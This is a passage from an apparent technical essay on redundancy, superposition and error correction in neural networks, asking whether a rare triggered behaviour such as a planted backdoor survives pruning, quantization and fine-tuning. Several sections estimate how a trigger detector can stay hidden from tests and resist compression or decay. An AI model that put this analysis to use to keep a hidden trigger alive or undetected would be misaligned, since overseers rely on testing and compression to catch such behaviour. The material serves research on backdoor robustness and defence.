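This averaging is a form of redundancy, with r = 100 in the example. Losing one neuron changes a pair's reading by about 1/100, whereas in the obvious design it deletes an AND completely. Since each neuron is used by about 4,950 pairs, its loss weakens all of them slightly. This protection comes with the design, which needs many neurons per pair to dilute the interference. But averaging does less than von Neumann's majority vote, because it shrinks errors without removing them. The same input also produces the same interference every time.

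Hänni and colleagues show that even with random weights drawn from a bell curve, a wide enough layer contains a readable AND for every pair of features, spread over all its neurons. The network may not use these values, since no later neuron has to read them. Training has produced related designs in small networks. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes one that gives each feature a sparse codeword over the neurons, and Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, obtained dense circuits on the universal AND task.

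### Errors that grow with depth

To recognize the eight-character string from the French example, a network must compute the AND of eight features, one for each matching character. A single layer could compute it, but at p = 0.1 only one neuron in 100 million receives all eight. Three successive layers of pairwise ANDs avoid this problem, with four in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third.

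However, errors carry over from each layer to the next. A layer that adds two readings can double their error, so an initial error of 0.015 can reach 0.12 after three layers and 0.48 after five. By then a present feature may be almost indistinguishable from an absent one. Each layer also adds its own interference.

Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each layer of ANDs with an error-correcting layer, much as von Neumann alternated computing and restoring steps. The correcting layer assigns each feature a random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. With d = 4,096 neurons and s = 4 active features, each set has about 32 neurons. The layer reads each feature and adds the reading, with the assigned sign, to every neuron in that feature's set. It then rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

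Ordinary neurons can do the rounding. The expression 3·max(0, x − 1/3) − 3·max(0, x − 2/3) is 0 for every x below 1/3 and 1 for every x above 2/3, and several such steps form a staircase. This removes any error smaller than 1/3 on a neuron. Some error remains because active features can share neurons. In the example, about one of a feature's 32 neurons also belongs to another active feature, so the corrected reading is off by about 1/32. In general, the remaining error is of order √(s/d).

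The rounding fails if the total error on a neuron exceeds 1/3. Each neuron collects reading errors from all the features assigned to it, including the inactive ones, so each error must be smaller when there are more features. For a fixed number of active features, the layer can tolerate reading errors of order d^(1/4)/m^(1/2). At m = d^1.5 this equals 1/√d, the smallest possible interference, so correction no longer helps. The active features must also be sparse enough that three seldom share a neuron, because the staircase stops at 2. The proof assumes s < d^(1/3).

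Within these limits, a network of alternating layers can run deep circuits on m features with about m^(2/3) × s² neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, but with four active features the figure rises to 160,000, and the logarithmic factors raise it further. The savings may therefore appear only in very wide networks.

The guarantee applies equally to rare triggers and common text because it does not depend on how often an input occurs. For any sufficiently sparse input fixed before the weights are chosen at random, the probability of failure falls faster than any power of m. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from the same need for correction and looks for signs of such correction in language models.

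### How many computations fit

Adler and Shavit derive their limit by counting. Suppose a network must compute an ordered list of m′ ANDs, each combining two of its m input features, and only its weights determine which list it computes. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 possible pairs, so the weights must hold about 18,900 bits to specify a list of 1,000 ANDs. At four bits per weight, that requires at least 4,700 weights, about as many as in a single layer with 69 inputs and 69 neurons. In general, the weights need order m′ log m′ bits. If the number of square layers and the bits per weight are fixed, each layer needs order √(m′ log m′) neurons.

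Their construction comes close to this limit, with order √m′ × log m′ neurons. In its basic form, each output has a random set of about log m neurons, called a channel, which receives both of the output's inputs. Averaging and thresholds then remove the noise completely, so any number of these layers can be stacked. The redundancy per output is of the same order as noisy gates require for hard functions, but here it keeps interference between channels small. The construction needs far more neurons when many features are active, since v active features multiply the number by about v × 2^v × log m.

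The universal AND uses far fewer neurons per output. Shi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the limit because the universal AND always computes the same set of pairs, so its weights do not have to encode a choice of pairs.

Adler and Shavit infer that pruning, quantization and similar methods can compress a model only so far before it loses accuracy. Shi and colleagues caution that this inference requires showing that the model's task satisfies the theorem's assumptions, and that a single specialized function may need far fewer weights. The limit also doesn't determine which behaviour a compressed model would lose, and an example that Adler and Shavit use to explain their treatment of errors shows that it could easily be a rare one. If several functions differ on only one input, and the network is allowed to be wrong on that input, it needs no weights to choose between them.

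### Small circuits and their on-indicators

Most capabilities need more than one gate. The circuits in superposition construction packs T small networks, or circuits, into a large network with d neurons per layer. Each circuit is w neurons wide, and Tw is greater than d, so the circuits must share neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input. Each circuit neuron is represented by r neurons in the large network, and its value is read by averaging them. Corresponding neurons in two circuits share at most one of these large-network neurons, so a neuron in an active circuit can shift the reading of its counterpart in another circuit by at most 1/r of its own value.

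An active circuit leaks some of its signal into inactive ones through the neurons they share. The inactive circuits' weights process this leak, and in the next layer part of it returns to the active circuits as noise. The first version of the construction relied on a wrong calculation of how these errors spread, and over several layers they grew too large. Without correction, the noise grows by a factor of about √(Tw/d) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever circuits have to share neurons. Storing a rarely active feature barely interferes with its neighbours, but a rarely used circuit adds noise even when it is off, because its weights still process the signal that leaks into it.

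The corrected version requires every inactive circuit to output exactly zero when its input is small, so only neurons that serve active circuits pass noise on. From the second layer on, the typical error in an active circuit at layer l is about √((l − 1)zT) × w/d, which grows with the square root of depth instead of exponentially. To keep even the worst errors small, T can be at most about d²/(zw)², ignoring logarithms. Capacity is therefore again roughly proportional to the number of weights in a layer.

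Some circuits do not meet this requirement on their own. For example, a circuit that rotates a two-dimensional vector also rotates any small error in it without shrinking the error. Such a circuit needs an on-indicator, a value α that is 1 when the circuit should run and 0 when it should not. In the French example, the string detector would set α. Each layer replaces α with max(0, 2α − 0.5) − max(0, 2α − 1.5), which turns any value below 0.25 into 0 and any value above 0.75 into 1.

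A hand-coded test of this design placed 557 rotation circuits, each four neurons wide, in a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and r = 6. An error of 1 in a rotated arrow meant the reading was no better than a guess. With one circuit active, the average error stayed below 1 for four of the five rotations, but the worst error stayed below 1 for only two. With three circuits active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation.

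The breakdown appeared to start in inactive circuits. When interference pushed a circuit's on-indicator above 0.25, the circuit began to switch on by mistake. Its neurons then let more noise through, which switched on further circuits. The construction worked only while T(w/d)² was below about 0.004. At this width that allows 250 circuits, whose 1,000 neurons would fit in the network without sharing. The allowed number of circuits grows with d², so if the same limit holds at 4,096 neurons per layer, the circuits could have about four times as many neurons as the network.

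### Interference and damage use the same margin

Damage to the weights, like interference, causes errors in what a later neuron reads. Borobia and colleagues prove that the best linear reading of a feature stays correct under any disturbance of the activations smaller than its margin. Any margin that interference uses up reduces the damage the reading can tolerate.

In the rotation test, an active circuit that shares a neuron with an inactive one can raise the inactive circuit's on-indicator by 1/6, or about 0.17. The indicator has to stay below 0.25, which leaves 0.08 for the effects of pruning, rounding or noise. Two such active circuits can raise it to 0.33 and start to switch the inactive circuit on, even without any damage.

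A larger r would reduce each neighbour's effect, but tight packing limits r. The r large-network neurons assigned to each circuit neuron come from a pool of 250, which contains 31,125 pairs. Each set of r neurons uses r(r − 1)/2 of these pairs, and no two circuits may use the same pair. Therefore, r can be at most 11 with 557 circuits and at most 5 with four times as many.

The error-correcting layer has the same trade-off. With 4,096 neurons and four active features, each correction leaves an error of about 0.031 in the readings. The next correction has to remove this error together with any caused by damage. A rough calculation, which requires the typical total error on a neuron to stay below 1/3, gives:

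| Features in the network | Features assigned to each neuron | Largest removable reading error | Left for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| 8,192 | 64 | 0.042 | 0.010 |
| 16,384 | 128 | 0.029 | none |

Doubling the number of features from 4,096 to 8,192 cuts the amount of damage the network can tolerate by more than half. That amount would be even smaller if the guarantee had to hold for every neuron, because some neurons receive more error than is typical.

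Tight packing can also leave a trigger with less margin against being missed than against a false alarm. For pairwise ANDs, Li and colleagues find that the best threshold lies above the midpoint of 1.5, because with so many inactive features, some produce unusually large interference. When active features are very few compared with the total, moving the threshold reduces the width needed to get every AND right from about 8s log m to 2s log m. With 20 of 40,960 features active and 4,096 dimensions, their formula puts the threshold at about 1.58, which leaves a margin of 0.58 against false alarms but only 0.42 against missing an AND that is present. Damage that weakens the trigger's own signal reduces the smaller margin.

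## Calculation: how much damage a redundantly stored behaviour can take

Interference and damage use up the same margin, so the damage a behaviour can take depends on how many neurons carry its signal and how high its cutoff is. A small model illustrates this numerically, but it does not describe any real network.

When the trigger is present, r neurons each output 1, and a later neuron averages them. The behaviour fires if this reading exceeds a cutoff c. Suppose damage deletes each of the r neurons independently with probability q. The reading is then the share of neurons that survive, which is 1 − q on average, and the behaviour fails if that share is c or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent quantities strays from its expected value, gives

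P(failure) ≤ exp(−2r(1 − q − c)²)

as long as q is below 1 − c. With c = ½ and q = 0.2, the bound is about 1.1 percent for r = 25 and 1.5 in 100 million for r = 100. It is a cautious bound, and the exact probabilities are much lower:

| Share deleted | r = 1 | r = 25 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.037% | 2 in 100 billion |
| 40% | 40% | 15% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 85% | 98% |

Extra copies protect the behaviour when q is below 1 − c but make failure almost certain when q is above it, much as voting helps only below a noise threshold. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* that developers can prune 50 to 60 percent of a language model's weights without retraining. If developers chose those weights at random, a behaviour with a cutoff of ½ would be at or past its limit of q = ½, however many neurons carried it.

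The model overestimates how much damage the behaviour can take in several ways. One is that it assumes each copy of the signal depends on a single weight, when a copy usually depends on more than one. If a copy needs two weights in a row, it survives with probability (1 − q)², and the average reading falls below ½ once q passes 29 percent. If it needs ten in a row, with no correcting step between them, the limit is 6.7 percent.

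The formula also assumes that deletions are independent and that the neurons carry equal shares of the signal. If the 100 neurons sit in four blocks of 25 and pruning removes each whole block with probability 0.2, the behaviour fails when at least two blocks are removed, which happens 18 percent of the time. If one neuron carries half the signal, losing it alone lowers the reading to ½ or less, so the chance of failure is at least 20 percent even with 99 others.

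### What redundancy costs

By Hoeffding's bound, 77 neurons are enough to keep the failure probability below one in a million at c = ½ and q = 0.2. The bound scales with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of neurons needed. Whether a network has enough neurons for this depends on how freely its features can share them.

The construction in *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* lets any two features share at most one neuron. If each feature uses r neurons, this limits d neurons to d(d − 1)/(r(r − 1)) features. For 1,000 neurons, the limit is about 1,665 features at r = 25 and 100 features at r = 100. The post warns that the limit may be out of reach, and at r = 100 it is ten times higher than the number of features that can actually fit.

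Mathematicians know this as a packing problem. Burgess, Danziger and colleagues (2024), in *Packing designs with large block size*, proved that the largest possible number of features is exactly n whenever

nr − n(n − 1)/2 ≤ d < (n + 1)r − n(n + 1)/2

For d = 1,000 and r = 100, n = 10 satisfies this, since 955 ≤ 1,000 < 1,045. Ten features also fit if each has 100 neurons to itself, so sharing gains nothing. This is because two random sets of r neurons overlap in r²/d neurons on average, which exceeds 1 when r is greater than √d, here about 32. When r is well above √d, the rule excludes almost all such pairs.

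At r = 25, the rule still leaves room for many features. A simple design divides 925 neurons into 25 groups of 37 and labels each feature with two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 36. In group i, the feature uses the neuron whose number is the remainder when a + b × i is divided by 37. Because 37 is prime, two different features can share a neuron in at most one group. The design holds 37², or 1,369, features. The same design with ten groups of 97 gives the figure for r = 10 below. The upper limits come from a bound by Johnson and Schönheim that Burgess and colleagues quote.

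| r | Failure at q = 0.2, c = ½ | Features without sharing | Pair-counting limit | Features that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 100 | 11,100 | 9,409 to 11,100 |
| 25 | 0.037% | 40 | 1,665 | 1,369 to 1,640 |
| 50 | 2 in a million | 20 | 407 | 27 |
| 100 | 2 in 100 billion | 10 | 100 | 10 |

This is a large loss, but most of it comes from the rule. If two features may share up to 24 of their 100 neurons, at least 10,000 features fit in the same 1,000 neurons, by a counting argument. However, the overlap then distorts the readings. Each active neighbour adds r/d = 0.1 to a reading on average, so four of them add 0.4, nearly enough to trigger a behaviour with a cutoff of ½.

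Where activations can be negative, random signs cancel most of that, so one active neighbour shifts the reading by about 1/√d, or 0.03, whatever the value of r. High redundancy therefore takes a lot of resources if the network must be guaranteed to work under the worst combination of neighbours, but far fewer if it only has to work on typical inputs.

### False alarms

The calculation so far counts only missed triggers, which a low cutoff makes unlikely, but the behaviour must also not activate on ordinary text. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a detector that fires by mistake on one ordinary prompt in 10,000 produces about 100 false activations for each real one. A test with 1,000 ordinary prompts would also have about a 10 percent chance of setting off the behaviour, so it would no longer be well hidden.

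Fewer false alarms require a higher cutoff. The calculation assumes a signal spread over all 4,096 neurons of a layer, with 100 other features active. Interference from those features shifts the reading by about 0.16 in either direction, and the calculation treats these shifts as following a bell curve. Deleting a share q of the neurons lowers the average triggered reading to 1 − q but reduces the interference only to √(1 − q) of its original size, so the signal becomes weaker relative to the interference. The last three columns give the share of triggered prompts on which the behaviour still fires.

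| Cutoff | False alarms on ordinary prompts | Share of activations that are false | No damage | 20% deleted | 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 1,100 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| 0.60 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99% | 92% | 52% |
| 0.76 | 1 in a million | 52% | 93% | 61% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 74% | 25% | 1% |

A detector tuned to be right about half the time it fires loses a third of its correct detections when 20 percent of the neurons are removed. More redundancy can't help, because the signal already uses the whole layer. The decline is gradual, unlike the sharp drop in the first model, because interference differs from prompt to prompt. Extreme values may be more common in real interference than in a bell curve, which would push the cutoff even higher.

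Much of this problem goes away if the behaviour fires only when two separate readings, with independent interference, both exceed 0.5. False alarms then fall to about one in 1.3 million, while the trigger still works on 96 percent of triggered prompts after 20 percent deletion and on 62 percent after 40 percent. The eight-character string suits this design because a network can read its characters separately before combining them. The false-alarm argument is therefore strongest against a behaviour that depends on a single noisy reading.

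### Pruning by score

Pruning methods used in practice remove the weights with the lowest scores, so the copies of a signal can all fail together. Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its size. Spreading a signal over more inputs protects it against random deletion, but it also makes each weight smaller and so more likely to be pruned by magnitude. Suppose a neuron has 4,096 inputs whose weights follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1/64, about 0.0156. If r = 100 inputs each carry 1 when the trigger is present, weights of 0.01 give a total of 1. Pruning the smaller half of the neuron's weights removes everything below about 0.0105, so if those 100 weights serve only the trigger, all of them are removed and the total drops to zero. With r = 25, the weights would be 0.04 and all of them would stay.

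The result depends on the scale of the neurons' outputs, though. If each of the 100 neurons outputs 0.1 instead of 1, the weights have to be 0.1, and none of them is at risk of being pruned.

The damage depends even more on whether the weights have other uses. In superposition, each of the 100 weights would be 0.01 plus whatever amount common features need. If these other amounts follow the same bell curve and are unrelated to the trigger, removing the smaller half of the layer's weights lowers the trigger's reading only from 1 to about 0.94, give or take 0.04, whereas removing a random half would lower it to about 0.5. A weight is larger and more likely to stay when its common part has the same sign as the trigger's 0.01, and when the signs differ, the two parts nearly cancel, so the weight was contributing little anyway.

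This calculation assumes that all inputs have similar activations, which is not true of large language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* that a few of their features have activations about 100 times the usual size. A small weight on such an input matters a great deal, and magnitude pruning removes it anyway. Their own method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as

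S = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared activations over a sample of calibration text. Wanda compares scores only among the weights that enter the same neuron and removes the same share from each. The calibration text is typically 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from a web corpus. If the trigger turns up in one passage in a million, the chance that any of the 128 contains it is about 0.013 percent.

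A neuron that only the trigger activates is therefore inactive on the whole sample. Its ‖Xⱼ‖ is zero, so every weight leaving it scores zero. Wanda removes all such weights as long as they make up less than the share it has to remove. Making the weights larger or adding a hundred more such neurons would not change this.

If a neuron also serves a common feature that is active at strength 1 on 5 percent of the 262,144 tokens, ‖Xⱼ‖ is about 114, and the neuron's outgoing weights are not at a disadvantage in Wanda's ranking. If all the inputs are about equally active, Wanda ranks the weights in the same order as magnitude pruning, and the shared trigger keeps its reading of about 0.94. The behaviour is therefore vulnerable at any stage where its signal passes only through neurons that nothing else uses.

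*OBC-Prune* (2026) notes that SparseGPT, unlike Wanda, also adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the ones it removes. The adjustment restores the layer's outputs only on the calibration text. Suppose two neurons always activate together on that text, but the trigger activates only one of them. SparseGPT can remove the weight from that neuron and strengthen the weight from the other, which preserves the common behaviour but loses the triggered one. Sharing neurons with common features therefore protects a triggered behaviour less against SparseGPT than against Wanda.

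The choice of calibration text has large effects even on abilities that are not rare. Xu and colleagues used SparseGPT to prune 60 percent of the weights of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The model kept 0.4 percent of its coding performance when the calibration text was ordinary web text, and 52.3 percent when it was a mixture that included code. With Wanda the figures were 1.3 and 14.7 percent. Code shares many features with other text, yet the model lost almost all of its coding performance when calibrated on web text, so a shared trigger may be less safe than the figure of 0.94 suggests.

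A test on a planted backdoor suggests the opposite. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) removed the attention heads that mattered least on clean data from a sentiment classifier, which should have destroyed the backdoor if it relied on heads of its own. The share of triggered negative reviews that the model labelled positive fell only from 41.7 to 31.7 percent, and fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning reduced it to 33.4 percent. This is consistent with a backdoor that uses the same heads as ordinary sentiment. However, the method also stopped pruning once accuracy fell too far, so it may have left some of the backdoor's own heads in place.

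### Rounding

If rounding errors are spread evenly, their typical (root-mean-square) size is the gap between neighbouring allowed values divided by √12. At 4 bits, the range has 15 gaps, so the typical error is about 0.0385 times half the width of the range. At 8 bits it is 17 times smaller, about 0.0023 times half the width.

Averaging over many neurons reduces these errors only if they are independent. Suppose the allowed values are 0.03 apart and a trigger uses weights of 0.04. If the errors were independent, with a typical size of 0.0087, one weight would typically be off by 22 percent and the sum of 25 weights by about 4 percent. But if all 25 weights are exactly 0.04, every one rounds to 0.03, and the sum is 25 percent too low, as it would be with a thousand neurons.

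The spread-out signal from the pruning example does worse, because its 100 weights of 0.01 all round to zero and the reading falls to zero. At 8 bits, with the same range, each weight would round to 0.0106 and the reading would rise harmlessly to 1.06.

Sharing helps again, because it makes the rounding errors differ from weight to weight. If each of the 100 weights is 0.01 plus an unrelated amount of typical size 0.0156, some round up to 0.03 and others round down to zero or −0.03. On average they still contribute almost exactly 0.01 each, so the total reading stays at 1.00, give or take 0.09. Audio engineers use the same effect when they add faint noise to a recording before rounding it, which keeps sounds quieter than one rounding step audible.

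Dividing a fixed signal among more neurons makes rounding more harmful, because each weight shrinks while the rounding error per weight stays the same. With 400 neurons instead of 100, the uncertainty in the reading doubles to 0.17. Extra neurons reduce the effect of rounding only if they add to the signal's total strength, which makes the signal stronger than the behaviour needs.

### Further training

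If the neuron at either end of a weight is off on every fine-tuning example, only weight decay changes that weight. In AdamW, the usual training algorithm, decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, a weight loses a millionth of its value per step, or about 1 percent over 10,000 steps. Halving it would take roughly 693,000 steps. A signal that passes through 32 such weights in a row without correction would lose about 27 percent of its strength after 10,000 steps. The remaining 73 percent would be above a cutoff of ½ but slightly below a cutoff of 0.76.

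Weight decay has a larger effect in pretraining, where learning rates are higher and runs are longer. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) treats a trained weight as a running average of past updates, in which older updates count exponentially less. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) puts the timescale of this average at about one divided by the fraction of the weight that each step removes. That is a million steps in the fine-tuning example, but only 25,000 steps at a pretraining learning rate of 0.0004.

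This has happened by accident in published models. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and some tokens never occur in the training text. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE, a model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0004. They found 251 tokens with embeddings close to zero, none of which occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. All but one of these embeddings had shrunk to a length of about 3 × 10⁻¹², as the decay formula predicts. Every token that occurred in the sample had an embedding of normal length, between 0.11 and 0.60.

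A behaviour that the model learned early in pretraining and never used again would fade in the same way if it had its own weights. Sharing weights prevents this too, at least for embeddings. Some models use a single table both to read tokens and to predict them, and prediction sends a gradient to every row at every step. None of the 101 such models that Liu and colleagues surveyed had a usable token with a near-zero embedding, whereas 67 of the 190 models with separate tables did. The gradient keeps the embeddings large but does not ensure that they still encode the same information.

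Tokens that are rare but not absent fall in between. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay hurts performance on rare tokens most, even when average loss hardly changes.

Sharing becomes a disadvantage during fine-tuning. AdamW scales its steps so that each moves a weight by about the learning rate. Over 10,000 steps at 0.00001, a weight whose steps go in random directions drifts by about 0.001, which is ten times what decay takes from a weight of 0.01 in the same period. If the 100 weights of the earlier example drift independently, the reading changes by only 1 percent, because most of the changes cancel. But fine-tuning follows a training objective, so its changes may not be independent, and redundancy doesn't protect against a change that affects every copy equally. If 55 percent of the steps push all 100 weights downward and the rest push them upward,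 each weight loses 0.01 and the trigger's reading falls to zero.

Training can still alter weights that only the trigger uses. Many language models use smooth activation functions, so their neurons are never completely off and can still pass small gradients. AdamW's scaling can turn a tiny but steady gradient into steps of nearly normal size.

Across their experiments in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found that models forgot examples faster than weight decay alone would have erased them, so updates made for other text must have done part of the damage. In one experiment, they showed a partly trained 7-billion-weight model benchmark questions four times each during training, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. After another 25,000 steps on other text, 87 percent of the gain had disappeared. Four repetitions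 are very few, however, and a behaviour reinforced thousands of times starts with a larger margin.

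## Theory: would training store a rare behaviour redundantly?

The calculations so far took the number of neurons that carry a trigger's signal as given. In a real model, training determines that number. Training reduces error on the training examples without accounting for any later damage, so redundancy would have to arise as a side effect. Theory gives reasons both to expect this and to doubt it, and many of the steps from theory to language models are inferences.

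### Why Bayesian learning can favour error correction

The most precise argument for redundancy comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different parameter settings behave identically. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) applies it to simple computer programs. Each program is a row of symbols on a tape, and a universal machine runs it by reading the symbols, often the same one many times. Each reading has a small, independent probability ε of error. These error probabilities turn the discrete set of programs into a continuous space, so each correct program is surrounded by a region where the errors are small enough to be harmless.

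Bayesian learning starts with probability spread over all parameter settings and shifts it toward those that predict the examples well. After n examples, a setting keeps a good share of its probability only if its average loss is within about 1/n of the best possible. A program implemented by a larger volume of settings within that limit ends up with more probability.

Suppose only one symbol is subject to misreading. If a single misreading can change the output, the chance of a wrong output is roughly proportional to ε. The loss grows as the square of that chance, ε², because the model already assigns every observation a tiny probability of error. It therefore stays below 1/n as long as ε is below about n^(−1/2). If the program gives the right answer despite up to s misreadings, a wrong output requires s + 1 of them, so its chance grows no faster than ε^(s+1). The loss then grows no faster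 than ε^(2(s+1)), and ε can be as large as n^(−1/(2(s+1))).

The room shrinks as n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient. This coefficient is 1/2 for the unprotected symbol and at most 1/(2(s + 1)) for the protected one.

| Misreadings survived (s) | Loss grows as | Limit on λ | Earlier limit | Room for ε after a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.001 |
| 1 | ε⁴ | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.032 |
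| 2 | ε⁶ | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.1 |

After a million examples, a program that survives one misreading has about 32 times as much room in this direction, ignoring constant factors. Bayesian learning therefore makes it about 32 times as probable as a program without error correction that fits the data equally well and is otherwise alike.

The theorem covers only errors at positions chosen in advance. Murfet and Troiani make no claim about the whole space of errors, because no later step can correct an error in the final write of the answer, and the correcting machinery uses symbols that the machine can also misread. They also argue that errors in different symbols of a typical program have strongly correlated effects, which can lower λ without any error correction.

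For pruning, it matters whether the program reads one symbol several times or stores several copies of it. A program that reads one symbol three times and takes the majority has λ = 1/4 for that symbol. If it instead stores the symbol in three places and takes the majority, λ is 3/4, both by direct calculation and by the general limit d/(2(C + 1)) for d positions and C correctable errors. That is worse than the 1/2 for a single unprotected copy with the other two places unused. If one intact copy out of two is enough, λ is again 1/2, and after a million examples the pair has about eight times the room of a single copy, but either copy can then set off a false alarm.

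Deleting a weight is like erasing a symbol from the tape, so rereading does not help. The kind of redundancy the theory most clearly favours would therefore not survive pruning. This comparison follows from Murfet and Troiani's formula, though they do not make it themselves.

Rarity weakens the preference further, because the loss is an average over inputs and only examples containing the trigger count toward protecting the behaviour. With the 25,600 doctored documents in Gaperon, the factor of 32 falls to about 13, and with ten documents it is less than 2. Murfet and Troiani add that with small or moderate amounts of data, a program that is wrong on some inputs can be more probable than a correct one if it fits well on average and has a lower λ. A program that ignores a rare trigger matches this description well.

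All this concerns Bayesian learning, and Murfet acknowledges that its relation to neural network training is not understood. It is also not known whether training tends to produce networks that correct errors at run time. Researchers could look for this tendency in backup components, which take over when another part of a network fails. They can also estimate learning coefficients in trained networks. Neubauer and Assis tracked these estimates while training toy networks with superposition, over a wide range of sparsities. But a low coefficient alone would not show whether a network had stored anything twice.

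### Learning in the presence of noise

Redundancy helps more directly if noise is present while the system learns. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved small networks of on/off nodes with noise present. In a typical network, each of eight nodes computed its next state from up to three others, and noise then flipped each node with a probability of about 1 percent. The networks had to compute either AND or XOR (whether exactly one input is 1) from two inputs, and selection kept those that most often gave the right answer.

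Of 150 randomly started populations, over 80 percent ended with networks that gave wrong answers less often than a single node flipped. The median network was wrong almost ten times less often. Most had developed an error-correcting code. They settled into one pattern of nodes for the answer 0 and another for 1, and the two patterns differed in nearly every node. After a random flip, the network typically returned to its pattern within a step or two.

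McCourt and colleagues then made permanent changes to the networks' rules and connections. Most of these changes destroyed the AND function in networks without an error-correcting code, but only a small percentage destroyed it in networks that had one. Error-correcting networks survived three successive changes to their rules as often as the others survived one. Protection that evolved against momentary noise therefore also protected against lasting damage. Because pruning is permanent, this result is more relevant to it than the theorem about misread symbols.

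It is less clear whether the result extends to rare behaviours. Selection counted errors on all four possible inputs equally. If one input had occurred only once in a million trials, always getting it wrong would barely have reduced a network's fitness. Noise also penalized larger and more densely connected networks, since every extra part can fail and every connection can pass on an error. Networks that evolved with noise to compute two unrelated ANDs developed a separate module for each, while those that evolved without noise had no obvious structure. Separate modules are close to the opposite of superposition. A noisy learning process might therefore protect a behaviour by giving it its own parts, which are the parts most vulnerable to pruning based on data that lacks the trigger.

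McCourt and colleagues point out that without noise there is no pressure to develop a first, small error-correcting code. Ordinary training does not add noise to a language model's neurons unless the developer uses a method such as dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step. Interference from other features could act like noise, because it changes from one input to the next.

A system can respond to noise by strengthening its signals instead of duplicating them. *Resource savings from fault-tolerant circuit design* (Tan and Chuang, 2023) compares the two approaches for logic gates. The resources needed to reduce the error rate through redundancy grow in proportion to log(1/target error). For very low target errors, redundancy therefore needs fewer resources than a better gate if the resources for a better gate grow faster than this logarithm, and more if they grow more slowly.

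In their example, a gate sends a signal of +R or −R using resources proportional to R, and an error occurs when noise pushes the signal past zero. If the noise follows a bell curve, a modest increase in R makes errors extremely rare, so strengthening the signal takes fewer resources than adding redundancy. If extreme values are common, redundancy takes fewer. Noise whose tails fall off exponentially is an intermediate case, where the outcome depends on the constants, which can be large. With gates that fail 0.5 percent of the time and a simple correcting circuit, each tenfold reduction in error takes about 1,360 more wires per signal, with three gates for each wire.

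Tan and Chuang did not study training, but their reasoning suggests that if interference follows a bell curve, as assumed in the false-alarm calculation, strengthening a trigger's signal should lower the training loss more efficiently than adding copies. A strong signal carried by a few weights resists rounding well, but it may not survive if those weights are pruned.

### What the training loss rewards

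A network has to store a behaviour once before it can store it redundantly, and toy networks don't represent some features at all. Elhage and colleagues trained theirs to minimize the squared error on each feature, weighted by its importance. When five equally important features shared two dimensions and each was active 5 percent of the time, the arrows representing them formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other arrows moved toward it and left it less space. Below a certain frequency, the length of its arrow dropped abruptly to zero, and the remaining four arrows formed two opposite pairs.

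A network should be able to store even a very rare feature if doing so adds almost no error on ordinary inputs. In the earlier example, two features share one neuron with opposite signs. If the common one is active with probability p and the rare one with probability t, dropping the rare feature gives an expected error of t, while sharing gives 2pt. At p = 0.01, sharing gives 50 times less error, however small t is. In the pentagon, however, the fifth arrow forces the other four out of their opposite pairs, so they interfere with one another even when the rare feature is absent. That error stays the same as the feature becomes rarer, while the benefit of storing it shrinks, so a rare enough feature is not worth storing.

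*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a similar rule for dividing a fixed amount of capacity among features. Features whose value is above a certain threshold each get a full dimension, those below 2/(k − 1) times that threshold get nothing, and those in between share dimensions. Here k is the kurtosis, which is higher when more of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. At k = 11 the lower cutoff is one fifth of the threshold, and at k = 3 or below no features share. When features in general are sparser, less valuable ones can therefore get some capacity, but any that remain below the lower cutoff still get none.

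A second copy of a stored behaviour improves the output much less than the first. Suppose the French trigger appears in one prompt in a million and one copy of its detector already works on 99 percent of those prompts. The first copy corrects the output on 0.99 prompts per million, and all further copies together can correct at most another 0.01. They also take up capacity that other features could use. Training on next-word prediction still rewards higher confidence after the answer is right, but a stronger signal through the same weights can also raise confidence. This is an inference from the form of the loss, and it assumes that nothing damages the network during training.

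Gradient descent may nevertheless spread a signal over many weights for reasons unrelated to protection. Suppose 100 neurons already respond to the string, and a later neuron adds up their outputs using weights that start at zero. The gradient is the same for all 100 weights, so they grow together, and each ends at 0.01 instead of one ending at 1. Weight decay also favours spreading if it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 0.01 for the spread-out signal and 1 for the concentrated one.

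The picture changes when the network also has to build the earlier parts of each copy:

| Weights in a row per copy | Sum of squares, one copy | Sum of squares, 100 weaker copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
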